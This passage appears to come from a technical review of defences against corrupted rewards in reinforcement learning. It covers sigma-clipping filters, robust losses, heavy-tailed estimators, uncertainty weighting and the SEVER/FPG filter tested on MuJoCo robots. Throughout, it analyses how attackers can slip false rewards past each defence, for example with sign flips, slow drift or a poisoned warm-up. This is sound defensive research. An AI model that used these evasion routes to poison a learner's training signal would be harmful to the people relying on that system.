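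With the 1s setting, the band keeps narrowing. Normally distributed rewards that pass a band of half-width a have a standard deviation of at most a/√3, so any multiplier below √3 ≈ 1.73 makes the next band narrower than the last. The filter eventually rejects almost all rewards, and the agent keeps training on old experience. Tashman and Cherkaoui do not report this. They may have used the 2s setting, or their rewards may have varied in a way that stopped the band from narrowing.

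A 3s band narrows only slightly, to 2.95 true standard deviations, so it rejects 0.31% of genuine rewards instead of 0.27%. However, it accepts larger false rewards than a narrower band would.

This narrowing is often useful in astronomy. *STATCONT* (2017), a program that finds the background level in telescope data, recalculates the standard deviation after each round of clipping and stops once the value barely changes. Each round lowers the deviation or leaves it unchanged, which is how the program removes bright features. STATCONT works on a fixed dataset, whereas an online filter keeps discarding new rewards for as long as the learner runs.

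Running the filter on artificial clean rewards and counting the rejections would reveal the problem before deployment. *Multi-site campaign on the open cluster M67* describes a similar check, in which astronomers ran their clipping procedure on generated random noise to make sure it did not remove too many normal points.

### Better rewards that fail, and false ones that pass

The calculation so far assumes that the agent's rewards are stable, but the purpose of training is to raise them. Suppose the running mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, and the agent finds a better antenna setting that earns 0.8. This reward is three standard deviations above the mean, so the filter discards it. The critics never learn from it, and the mean stays at 0.5, so the filter will discard the next 0.8 too.

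Whether the agent can recover depends on the size of the improvement. If rewards under the new setting average 0.8, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of them fall below 0.7 and pass the filter. Those that pass average about 0.65, so they gradually pull the band upward. If rewards under the new setting average 1.0, only about one in 740 passes. The filter can therefore adapt to gradual improvement but may block nearly all the rewards that follow a sudden, large one.

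Partial rejection can also make the critics assign a higher value to the worse of two actions. Suppose one action earns 0.7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another earns 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.02. While the band remains at 0.3 to 0.7, the filter removes the upper half of the first action's rewards, and the rest average 0.62. Nearly all of the second action's rewards pass, so it appears better. *The Intrinsic Scatter of Galaxy Scaling Relations* (2021) identifies a similar problem in astronomy, where sigma clipping removes some of the most informative points and distorts estimates of how much galaxies vary.

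Clipping also hides the difference between good and excellent settings once the data rate exceeds 2. The standard setup has two receivers, and their combined rate reaches 2 when each receives a signal as strong as the interference and noise together. Tashman and Cherkaoui do not report how often genuine rates exceeded 2.

False rewards pass the filter when they resemble recent genuine ones. If the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the band runs from −0.1 to 0.3. An attacker who reverses the sign of a true reward of 0.05 produces −0.05, which passes. A sign check would catch it in the radio network, but not in a task where genuine rewards can be negative. If genuine rewards are spread symmetrically around zero, reversing all of them leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged. The filter would then flag reversed rewards as often as genuine ones, even though the reversal makes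 the best action look like the worst.

Slow changes also pass the filter. If a sensor drifts a little each day, each false reward is close to the previous ones, and the filter's band moves with the fault. Tashman and Cherkaoui expect their method to handle biased shifts, spikes and bursts because it detects unusual values instead of the pattern of a particular attack. That is plausible for spikes, but a shift that stays inside the band does not produce unusual values.

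Even a large spike can pass, because the filter tests the clipped reward instead of the raw one. With a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the filter accepts rewards from 1.3 to 2.1. If it receives a false reward of 100, it clips the reward to 2 and then accepts it.

### The trusted warm-up

The filter depends on its first 10 rewards being genuine. They always are in the simulation, because the attack starts only after the warm-up. An operator would need some other reason to trust those rewards, such as collecting them in a laboratory or on a link that nobody else can reach.

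Even if all ten rewards are genuine, they also give an imprecise estimate of the spread. *Searching for Molecular Signatures in 14 Transiting Exoplanets with SPIRou* (2026) bases its clipping on an approximate formula for the standard error of an estimated standard deviation, σ/√(2(N − 1)), where σ is the true value and N is the number of measurements. For N = 10, the standard error is 24% of σ. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the initial band extends 1.53 true standard deviations and rejects 13% of genuine rewards. If it is too high by that amount, the filter rejects about 1% of genuine rewards but accepts larger false ones. The mean of 10 rewards is also typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. Finally, the rewards come from an untrained agent, so they reflect poor performance.

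One false reward in the warm-up does much more damage. Suppose nine genuine rewards are 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.09, which gives a band from 0.32 to 0.68. Adding a false reward of 2 raises the mean to 0.65 and the standard deviation to 0.46. The band now runs from −0.27 to 1.57, so the filter would accept a false reward of 1.5, or a true reward of 0.25 that an attacker had changed to −0.25.

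Applying the same two-deviation test to the warm-up would catch this single false reward, but it can miss two false rewards. If two of the 10 rewards are false and equal, they raise the standard deviation so much that neither can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however large they are. Statisticians call this masking. NIST gives an example in which repeated use of Grubbs' test ends after the first round because it finds no outliers, while a test designed for several outliers finds three.

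### Possible repairs

The simplest way to stop the band from narrowing is to divide the estimated standard deviation by 0.88, because filtering with a two-standard-deviation band reduces the standard deviation of normally distributed rewards to 0.88 of its true value. This keeps the band at 2 true standard deviations, but the correction is exact only for normally distributed rewards.

A filter can also measure the centre and spread with medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The learner finds the median reward, measures how far each reward lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the result by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. For the 10 warm-up rewards that include the false 2, the median is 0.51 and the scaled median distance is 0.11. The band runs from 0.29 to 0.73, close to the band from the nine genuine rewards alone. *Robust Chauvenet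 Outlier Rejection* (2018) examines several replacements for the mean and standard deviation and notes that the more robust ones are less precise.

Medians reduce the narrowing but do not prevent it. If the learner still uses only accepted rewards, a two-deviation band settles near 1.85 true standard deviations and rejects about 6.4% of genuine rewards, rather than 15%. To stop the narrowing altogether, the learner can calculate the limits from rejected rewards as well as accepted ones, as Maity and Mitra do in their 2024 method. It must then use medians or similar measures, because the data include the false rewards.

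Another repair is to keep separate statistics for different situations. Suppose the radio channel is clear half the time, with rewards near 0.9, and poor the other half, with rewards near 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.05 within each condition. A single band for both conditions runs from about 0 to 1.2, so it accepts a reward that an attacker has scaled from 0.9 to 0.3. A separate band for the clear channel runs from 0.8 to 1.0 and rejects it. Separate bands would also keep the filter from flagging a change in the channel as an attack.

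However, at a contamination rate of 1% and a confidence level of 95%, the formula Maity and Mitra use to set cut-offs needs about 250 rewards from each state-action pair before the cut-offs are usable. Because radio channels vary continuously, an engineer would have to group similar states or predict the expected reward from the state.

In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) make better use of rare visits to a pair of state and action by delaying the update. Their learner collects rewards for each pair over a long batch of steps, calculates a trimmed average for each, and updates all its value estimates once at the end. They prove that the error from corrupted rewards does not grow when some pairs are rarely visited, whereas it did in the guarantee for an earlier method. In a simulation with 100 states and 40 actions, they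 replaced between 0.1% and 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and also corrupted some of the observed states. Over 100 runs, the batch learner's estimates stayed close to the correct values, while those of ordinary Q-learning did not. They do not report detection rates.

With 4,000 state-action pairs, the proof requires batches of at least 80,000 steps times a logarithmic factor, while Maity and Mitra tested batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot choose when to strike, but the attacker in the radio simulation strikes when the agent performs well.

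That timing also makes deletion more harmful. If the attacker changes every reward during the agent's best periods, a filter that catches them all also deletes all the experience from those periods. The learner could instead quarantine rejected transitions by storing them where the critics cannot use them. If many quarantined rewards cluster around 0.8 soon after a policy change, the agent may have found a better setting. But a steady fault could produce the same cluster, so the learner needs other evidence, such as the receivers' own record of the data that arrived. If that evidence confirms the rewards, the learner can move the transitions into the replay buffer and recalculate the band. Soft actor-critic can learn from experience that an older policy collected, so the transitions remain useful after the delay.

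## Loss functions that limit the influence of extreme rewards

A running average filter accepts or rejects each reward, and loses any good reward it rejects. A learner can instead change the critic's loss so that the critic learns from every reward but extreme ones have little influence. This method flags no rewards, so it has no catch rate or false rejection rate, but researchers can measure how far false rewards shift the critic's estimate and how far the loss itself shifts it when every reward is genuine.

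### What each loss does with a large error

Write e for the temporal-difference error. The three common losses are

squared: ½e²

absolute: |e|

Huber: ½e² if |e| ≤ τ, and τ|e| − ½τ² otherwise

The gradient of the loss determines how strongly each error e pulls the estimate up or down. The size of this pull is |e| for the squared loss and 1 for the absolute loss. For the Huber loss, it is |e| up to the threshold τ and stays at τ beyond it. The table gives each loss followed by its pull, with τ = 1.

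| Error | Squared | Absolute | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.125 / 0.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 / 5 | 5 / 1 | 4.5 / 1 |
| 99 | 4,900.5 / 99 | 99 / 1 | 98.5 / 1 |

In the running example (V = 10, step size 0.1), a false reward of 100 produces an error of 99. This moves V to 19.9 under the squared loss, but only to 10.1 under the absolute and Huber losses. The absolute loss makes equally large updates for tiny errors, so with a fixed step size the estimate keeps moving back and forth around the right value. The Huber loss avoids this because it behaves like the squared loss when errors are small.

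With repeated training, the estimate settles on the mean of the targets under the squared loss, the median under the absolute loss, and somewhere between under the Huber loss. For the replay buffer with nine rewards of 1 and one false 100, with V′ held at 10, the estimate settles at 19.9 under the squared loss, 10.11 under the Huber loss and exactly 10 under the absolute loss. Maity and Mitra point out that if the genuine reward for an action in a given state never varies and fewer than half the rewards are false, the median recovers the genuine reward exactly once enough data have arrived.

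Other losses go further than the Huber loss, with gradients that shrink again as the error grows. *CAWR* (2025), a method for learning policies from stored data, compares the Huber loss with two of these, Skew and Flat. With such losses, a false reward of a million would have almost no effect, but the same would be true of a correct reward if the current estimate were far from it. These losses can also be harder to minimise. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, chose the Huber loss partly because it is convex, so it has no false minima for training to get stuck in.

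### From error clipping to robust value losses

Mnih and colleagues' Atari agent, the deep Q-network, clipped its temporal-difference errors, and many later programs did the same. Patterson and colleagues argue that the resulting update does not minimise any known loss, because the target contains the critic's own estimate of the next state and the update ignores how that estimate changes. The programs are often said to minimise a Huber loss because clipping produces the Huber gradient. Patterson and colleagues describe what the update converges to as an open question. They also cite later tests by Obando-Ceron and Castro, in which the benefit of clipping was inconsistent across a wider set of tasks.

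Their alternative applies the Huber function to the average error in each state, whereas the deep Q-network clips each error separately. This difference matters when rewards are corrupted. With the ten stored visits, clipping each error gives an estimate of 10.11, while averaging first gives 19.9, the estimate at which the average error is zero. More generally, Patterson and colleagues point out that when the critic can store a separate value for each state, the squared, absolute and Huber versions of their loss all have the same solution, the expected return, which is wrong if the rewards are false.

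Their loss does improve how a critic with limited capacity divides its errors among states. In Cliff World, an agent walks along a cliff edge and receives a large penalty if it steps off. It only needs to learn that stepping off is worse than continuing along the edge, but a squared loss makes the network use its capacity to fit the exact size of the penalty. In a two-state task where the critic could not tell the states apart, the squared loss led to a solution about twenty times worse than the Huber version's. On simple random walks, the squared loss performed slightly better.

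QRC-Huber is an algorithm for control tasks. Its network has a second output that predicts the average error, and the algorithm clips this prediction. It does not clip the newest temporal-difference error in the main part of the update, so a single false reward of 100 would have its full immediate effect. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, QRC-Huber had an average scaled score of 0.53 over 30 runs per game, compared with 0.47 for the same algorithm with a squared loss and 0.36 for a deep Q-network. No reward in these games exceeds 1, and the experiments did not include corrupted rewards, so the scores are evidence that the algorithm learns stably but little evidence of how well it filters corrupted rewards.

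*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) includes tests with noisy rewards. Kobayashi objects that Huber-like losses and gradient clipping never fully exclude bad data. Some other methods drop an update when its gradient is too large. The new algorithm compares the critic's estimate with its target after passing both through an S-shaped curve that flattens near the highest and lowest values the critic currently predicts.

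In the running example, suppose the critic's values range from 0 to 20 and V = 10. With a single curve and Kobayashi's standard sharpness setting, errors of 0.5, 5 and 99 produce pulls of about 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The false reward's pull is capped, much as under a Huber loss. If V is 20, the pull from an error of 99 drops to 0.09, so the algorithm nearly excludes a false reward only when the estimate is near the end of the range. The full version places several curves side by side to create more flat regions.

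Kobayashi trained each method 28 times on HalfCheetah and on Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. In the noisy condition, a random draw around the recent average replaced every reward. The new algorithm still performed well on both tasks, while a standard actor-critic lost more performance. The published curves pool these runs with others in which Kobayashi weakened the critic's usual stabilisers, so the benefit under noisy rewards alone is unknown. The noise was also symmetric, and no attacker chose it. Kobayashi warns that excluding experience could slow learning in tasks with many possible actions to explore.

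### A rare success looks like a false reward

Suppose an action earns 1 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%, and every reward is genuine. The mean is 1.99. A Huber loss with a threshold of 1 settles at the estimate m where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.99(m − 1) = 0.01 × 1, so m ≈ 1.01

With the absolute loss, the estimate settles at 1. If another action always earns 1.5, an agent that uses either loss will choose that action and lose a quarter of the reward it could have earned.

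Suppose instead that the true reward is always 1 and an attacker changes 1% of the rewards to 100. The learner receives the same rewards as before and again settles at 1.01, which is now almost right. No loss that depends only on the received rewards can give an estimate of 1.99 in the first case and 1 in the second. The loss that Patterson and colleagues propose averages first, so it gives 1.99 in both.

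Raising the threshold makes the learner undervalue rare successes less, but it also gives false rewards more influence. The estimate is 1 + τ/99, so it reaches the true mean of 1.99 when τ is about 98, and at that threshold a false 100 has its full effect. *Nonlinear Bandit* (2026) divides each error by the expected noise before applying a Huber-type threshold. (A bandit is a task in which each choice earns a reward but does not affect later situations.) This is sensible when the noise level varies, but the learner still undervalues the rare success. With a threshold of one standard deviation, which is 9.85 for these rewards, the estimate rises only to 1.10.

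Sparse-reward tasks, in which the agent earns nothing until it succeeds, are the most exposed to this problem. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) describes large, sparse rewards as a prominent difficulty in reinforcement learning even without corruption, because they make training very slow. How much more a Huber loss slows training depends on why success is rare.

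If the agent seldom reaches the goal but always receives a reward of 100 there, a critic trained with the Huber loss eventually learns the right value for the final step, but takes much longer than with the squared loss. Starting from an estimate of 0 with a step size of 0.1, the critic gets within 1 of the true value in 44 visits with the squared loss. With the Huber loss, the estimate moves by only 0.1 per visit, so the critic needs 990 visits. A robot that succeeds in one episode out of a hundred would need 99,000 episodes instead of 4,400, unless it replays its successes from a buffer.

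If the same action in the same state usually yields a reward of 1 but sometimes, by chance, yields 100, the estimate stays at 1.01 no matter how much data the learner collects. Learners that sort rewards into bins and train with a cross-entropy loss can have a related problem. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) note in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* that these learners tend to assign unfamiliar cases to the most common bin.

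### Estimators for heavy-tailed rewards

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Zhuang and Sui (2021) give financial prices and network routing times as examples in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. An estimator for such rewards should converge to the true mean, including the contribution of rare successes, without a single extreme value ruining the estimate before it converges.

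One approach is truncation. For rewards X₁, …, Xₙ, the learner computes

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Xₜ · 1{|Xₜ| ≤ Bₜ}, where Bₜ = √(ut / ln(1/δ))

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a reward larger than the cut-off Bₜ counts as zero. The method assumes the rewards are independent draws from one distribution and their mean square is at most a known number u. The estimate is then within 4√(u ln(1/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhuang and Sui also give a version for rewards with infinite variance, in which the error shrinks more slowly.

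The cut-off grows with the number of rewards, so the learner eventually counts rare successes. In the example, the mean square is about 101. At δ = 0.01, the cut-off is 4.68√t, so it passes 100 at the 456th reward. The learner zeroes the first few successes and counts all later ones. The guarantee places the estimate within 0.87 of 1.99 after 10,000 rewards and within 0.09 after a million.

The growing cut-off also helps an attacker. Someone who controls 1% of the rewards and always reports a reward just under the cut-off would raise the estimate by about 3.1 after 10,000 rewards, and the error would keep growing. Estimators for heavy tails are designed for genuine extreme values. The attacker's rewards break the assumption about the mean square, so the error doesn't contradict the guarantee.

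Maity and Mitra's trimmed average is also designed to withstand an attacker. Its error is at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(ln(8/δ)/n)), where σ is the standard deviation of genuine rewards and ε is the contamination rate. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the false rewards, so even a reward of a million can't push the error above it. But the σ√ε term doesn't shrink with more data. In the example it is 9.85 × 0.1 = 0.985, almost exactly the gap between the two possible answers, 1 and 1.99. In their simulations on small standard tasks, including FrozenLake and Taxi, their learner came close to the correct values, while ordinary Q-learning made large errors.

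Another heavy-tail estimator, the median of means, divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Whether the estimate reflects the rare success depends on the block size. In blocks of 100, about 37% contain no success and another 37% contain exactly one, so the median block contains one success and averages 1.99. In blocks of 10, 90% contain none, and the median is 1. A single false reward of a million corrupts the average of only one block, so the median barely changes. At a contamination rate of 1%, however, 63% of the blocks of 100 contain at least one false reward, and large false rewards can shift the median arbitrarily far.

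Computing the median of means also requires going back over the whole history at each step, so Zhuang and Sui use truncation in their version of Q-learning. They set a separate cut-off for each state and action, and add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. They prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. When the rewards have finite variance, this bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does for bounded rewards.

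Zhuang and Sui's deep-learning version, Heavy-DQN, groups similar states and counts the visits to each group. They tested it on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added noise with infinite variance to every reward. Over 24 runs, Heavy-DQN quickly reached a near-optimal policy. Two other learners, one that clipped rewards to between −5 and 5 and one that did not clip them, got stuck on worse policies. The results are reported as curves, without a table of scores.

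Part of the gain may have come from increased exploration rather than from filtering. With the best setting found, the cut-off for a group of states stays below 1 until the 67th visit. Mountain Car's normal reward is −1 per step, so early on the learner replaces even clean rewards with 0. This makes rarely tried actions look better than they are, which could encourage the exploration that the task requires. A run with clean rewards would help separate the two effects.

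More recent work relaxes the assumptions. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound that depends mainly on the variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range, so a very large possible reward adds little to the bound if it is rare enough. *Quantile of Means* (2026) covers non-negative losses whose variance is finite but unknown, which removes the need to guess u. Heavy tails still increase regret when the variance is infinite. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026), worst-case regret over T steps then typically grows as T^(1/α), where α is the highest power of the reward with a finite average. Ignoring constants, that is about 464 for α = 1.5 and T = 10,000, compared with 100 for rewards with finite variance.

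### Weighting each reward by the learner's uncertainty

A false reward does the most harm where the learner has little other evidence. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore reduce the weight of rewards from unfamiliar situations. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extended the idea to nonlinear models and to tasks with many steps. Their learner chooses the function f that minimises

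Σ wₛ (f(zₛ) − rₛ)², where wₛ = min(1, α/Uₛ)

Here zₛ is the situation and action that produced the reward rₛ, and α is a tuning parameter. The uncertainty Uₛ measures how much another plausible function could differ from the current estimate at zₛ, relative to how much the two differ on past data. The many-step version replaces rₛ with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

In a table with one entry for each state and action, the uncertainty after n visits is about 1/√(n + 1). With α = 0.1, the first reward has a weight of 0.1, the 25th has a weight of 0.5, and the 100th and all later rewards have a weight of 1. The weight does not depend on the size of the reward, so a false reward of 100 in a familiar state gets full weight, and only the many earlier rewards there limit its effect.

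The weights keep wₛUₛ from exceeding α, which limits how much each unit of corruption can add to the error in the estimate, whichever rewards the attacker changes. If ζ is the total size of the changes to the rewards, the corruption adds at most an amount proportional to αζ to the margin of error that the learner must allow for. Ye and colleagues set α in inverse proportion to ζ, so this amount stays constant.

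The resulting regret over T rounds is of order √T + ζ, compared with √T + ζ√T for some earlier methods. If an attacker changes 100 of 10,000 rewards by 1 each, the two bounds come to 200 and 10,100, ignoring constants. The second figure is no better than the regret of an agent that learns nothing, since an agent in this task can lose only about 1 per round. The √T + ζ guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the agent's action before choosing the corruption.

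It assumes that expected rewards lie in a known range, that ordinary noise has light tails, and that the model is simple enough for past data to determine most predictions. It also needs a bound on ζ. If the operator sets this bound too low, the regret may grow in proportion to T, so the agent may never stop making mistakes that lose reward. Setting it too high reduces the weight of genuine rewards for longer.

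Because ζ adds up the sizes of the changes to rewards, one false reward of a million exceeds any reasonable bound on it. The learner should therefore first clip rewards to the range possible in the task. Steady corruption is also a problem, because ζ then grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. If 1% of rewards are each changed by 1, ζ equals T/100, which matches √T at 10,000 rounds and is ten times larger at a million.

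Like the Huber loss, this weighting slows learning from a first success, because that success usually happens in an unfamiliar state. Ye and colleagues partly offset this by adding a bonus for uncertainty when the agent chooses actions. The bonus leads the agent back to the unfamiliar state, and the weight rises as evidence accumulates, whereas a Huber loss has no such way to restore the weight of a rare success.

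*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same weight to people's comparisons of two behaviours. The algorithm calculates the weight before it receives the person's answer, so a dishonest answer cannot influence its own weight. C reversed answers can widen the margin of error by at most χC, where χ is the limit that plays the role of α.

### Why small errors in one direction pass

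All these methods limit the influence of large errors or unfamiliar situations, so they do not limit a small, steady bias in familiar states. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 0.5 to every reward in a state that leads back to itself, where V has settled at 10 with γ = 0.9. The first temporal-difference error is 0.5, which is below the Huber threshold, so the loss does not reduce its effect on the critic. The errors shrink as V rises and reach zero when V is 15. At γ = 0.99, the same fault would raise the estimate by 50, still without producing an error larger than 0.5.

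Changing the loss does not correct a constant bias in the rewards. If every reward is 0.5 too high, raising the estimate by 0.5 leaves the errors unchanged, so the estimate that minimizes any loss based on those errors also rises by 0.5. A bias that affects all actions equally may do little harm to the policy. But if two actions have true rewards of 1 and 1.3 and only the first is biased, its reward appears to be 1.5, which makes the worse action look better.

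A fault can bias the Huber estimate without affecting every reward. If the true reward is always 1 and 20% of reports are 0.9 too high, the estimate is 1.18, an error about eighteen times larger than the one from changing 1% of rewards to 100. Minimizing the absolute loss would still give exactly 1, because most reports are correct and identical. This advantage nearly disappears once genuine rewards vary. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same fault moves the median by 0.17 and the mean by 0.18.

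Maity and Mitra's proof of the minimum error relies on this kind of overlap. They construct two tasks with different true values and choose an attack for each so that the learner receives rewards with the same distribution in both. The learner therefore cannot tell from the rewards which task it is in, whatever loss it uses.

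## Removing outliers before the policy update

A robust loss caps each error separately, so it does little about many modest errors that all push the estimate the same way. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) examines a whole batch of experience, deletes the samples that pull hardest in a shared direction, and then updates the policy. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced FPG as the first method with a meaningful guarantee when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of all episodes. Earlier guarantees against such attackers held only if that share shrank toward zero as training went on.

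In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the task and the algorithm, sees each action and its true outcome, and can then replace both the reward and the next state. The only limit is that the attacker can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the episodes. They give the example of a chatbot, where a hostile user fully controls one conversation.

### Fitting action values to a batch

FPG modifies natural policy gradient, which alternates between estimating how good each action is and shifting the policy toward the better ones. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The estimate is linear, Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a known list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights to learn.

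For each training sample, the agent starts from some state and action, follows its policy, and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, so a run lasts 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. The sum of the rewards in a run is an unbiased estimate of Q. After many runs, the learner chooses the weights w that minimise the squared gap between these sums and the fitted values w · φ(s, a). It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η w · φ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if η = 0.1 and two equally likely actions have fitted values of 1 and −1, the first action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

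The targets in this regression are sums of rewards, not the critic's own estimates, so a false reward cannot spread from state to state as it does in temporal-difference learning. But an attacker can give a corrupted run any total reward, and an extreme total will distort a least-squares fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary regression with SEVER, a routine for training many kinds of model on data with outliers (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, *Sever*, 2018).

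### How SEVER chooses what to delete

SEVER works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the samples.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient, which gives the direction and strength of that sample's own pull on the weights. In least squares, it is proportional to the sample's error times its features.
3. Find the direction along which the gradients vary most around their mean.
4. Score each sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
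5. If the average score is below a set limit, stop and keep the fit.
6. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, delete every sample that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

With only one weight, there is only one direction. Suppose nine samples have a gradient of −1 and one has a gradient of 9, so that the mean is 0, as it is after an exact fit. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the mean, so the nine samples each score 1 and the tenth scores 81. The threshold is drawn uniformly from 0 to 81. The filter always removes the outlier, because the threshold never exceeds its score. It removes the clean samples only if the threshold is 1 or less, which has a probability of 1/81. Otherwise, the learner refits to the nine remaining samples and stops because their gradients have no spread.

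The random threshold makes a sample's chance of deletion proportional to its score. In this example, SEVER deletes one corrupted sample and, on average, 9/81 or about 0.11 clean ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that while the spread is above the limit, the total score of the corrupted samples is at least as high as that of the clean ones, so on average SEVER deletes at least as many corrupted samples as clean ones. They also prove that at ε = 1%, there is at least a 90% chance that the deleted clean samples make up no more than 10% of the batch, a loose bound that is ten times the share of corrupted samples.

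The choice of direction matters when there are many weights. Suppose there are 10,000, and clean gradients vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each. A clean gradient then has a length of about 100, give or take 0.7. If an attacker shifts 1% of the gradients by 10 in one common direction, the typical length of those gradients rises only to 100.5, so a filter that deletes long gradients would miss most of them. But along the shared direction, the corrupted gradients score about 99 on average and the clean ones about 1. SEVER can find this direction if the batch is large enough.

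Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of SEVER that deletes a fixed share of the samples in each round. They used it on a spam classifier with 1% false training examples, across 96 versions of an attack. SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 3% on clean data. The worst errors of the alternatives, which included deleting samples with large losses or large gradients, ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% contamination, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%, because some false examples had no gradient until SEVER had deleted others. A third round of deletion reduced the error on the difficult attacks to 7.4% or less.

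### What the proofs guarantee

Zhang and colleagues measure the result by the policy's shortfall, the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. They prove three results about how the shortfall depends on ε:

- No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order ε, even with unlimited data.
- Ordinary natural policy gradient, with no filter, achieves order √ε if false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the range of the average genuine rewards.
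- FPG achieves order ε^(1/4) even if false rewards can be any size.

| Contamination rate | Lower limit for any method (ε) | No filter, bounded false rewards (√ε) | FPG, unbounded false rewards (ε^(1/4)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The proof of the lower bound uses two tasks that an attacker can make look alike. In both, the agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to a state that gives no reward. The second action reaches the rewarding state half the time. The first reaches it with probability (1 − ε)/2 in one task and (1 + ε)/2 in the other, so the best action differs between the tasks. By changing the next state in a share ε of episodes, the attacker can make the first task look like the second. A learner that cannot tell the tasks apart may choose the wrong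 action, which lowers its expected return by ε/(2(1 − γ)). At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this loss is 0.5, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

The other two exponents come from the regression. When false rewards are bounded, each corrupted run can shift the fit only by a limited amount, and the mean squared error of the fitted values is of order ε. With unbounded false rewards and SEVER, the error is of order √ε. The policy's shortfall grows with the square root of this error, so it is of order √ε in the bounded case and ε^(1/4) in the unbounded case.

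The guarantee for bounded rewards is stronger and requires no filter, so FPG is more useful when genuine rewards have no firm limit at which to clip them.

Both guarantees hold only if the linear formula for Q is correct, there are few actions, and genuine rewards have limited variance. The agent must also be able to start its runs from states that cover those the best policy visits, which a physical robot often cannot do. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that explores for itself, but its guarantee covers only bounded false rewards and is only of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. At ε = 1%, the factor ε^(1/7) alone is already 0.52.

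The constants are also large. FPG's bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. If every other factor were 1, the bound at ε = 1% would exceed 3,000, although no policy in such a task can earn more than 100 on average. The contamination rate would have to be below one in a hundred million for the bound to fall below 100. The theory describes how harm scales with contamination, but experiments are needed to measure how well the method works at realistic rates.

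### Six simulated robots under attack

Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a neural-network method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They tested it on six movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by δ. For each learner, the researchers used whichever δ out of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 did the most damage. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

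Unfiltered TRPO learned well from clean rewards but failed on all six tasks under the strongest attack (δ = 64 on every task). With the filter, the agent matched TRPO's clean-reward performance under attack. It also did so when the rewards were clean, a test many papers omit. The results are plotted, with no table of scores, and three seeds are few for tasks where runs can differ widely.

In a separate demonstration at δ = 100, Half-Cheetah learned to run backward without filtering and forward with it. If corrupted episodes otherwise resemble clean ones, corrupting 1% of the rewards reverses the sign of the average reward once δ exceeds 99, as in the earlier left-or-right example. Running backward then appears to yield more reward than running forward.

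At δ = 64, the average reported reward is still 35% of the true reward, so the average cannot by itself explain why TRPO failed. A likely reason is that corrupted episodes are unevenly spread across batches. Each update uses 25,000 steps, or 25 full-length episodes of 1,000 steps. At a contamination rate of 1%, about 78% of these batches contain no corrupted episodes, but a single corrupted episode raises a batch's rate to 4%. The average reported reward in that batch is then −1.6 times the true one at δ = 64, compared with 0.8 times at δ = 4. TRPO also trains its critic, the value network, on the false totals, which affects later updates.

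### How much the filter caught

Zhang and colleagues plot the share of corrupted data that the filter removed at each attack size on Humanoid, the hardest task. The appendix has matching plots for the other tasks. They report that the filter caught more of the corrupted data as δ increased, but they do not state the percentages or report how much clean data the filter deleted.

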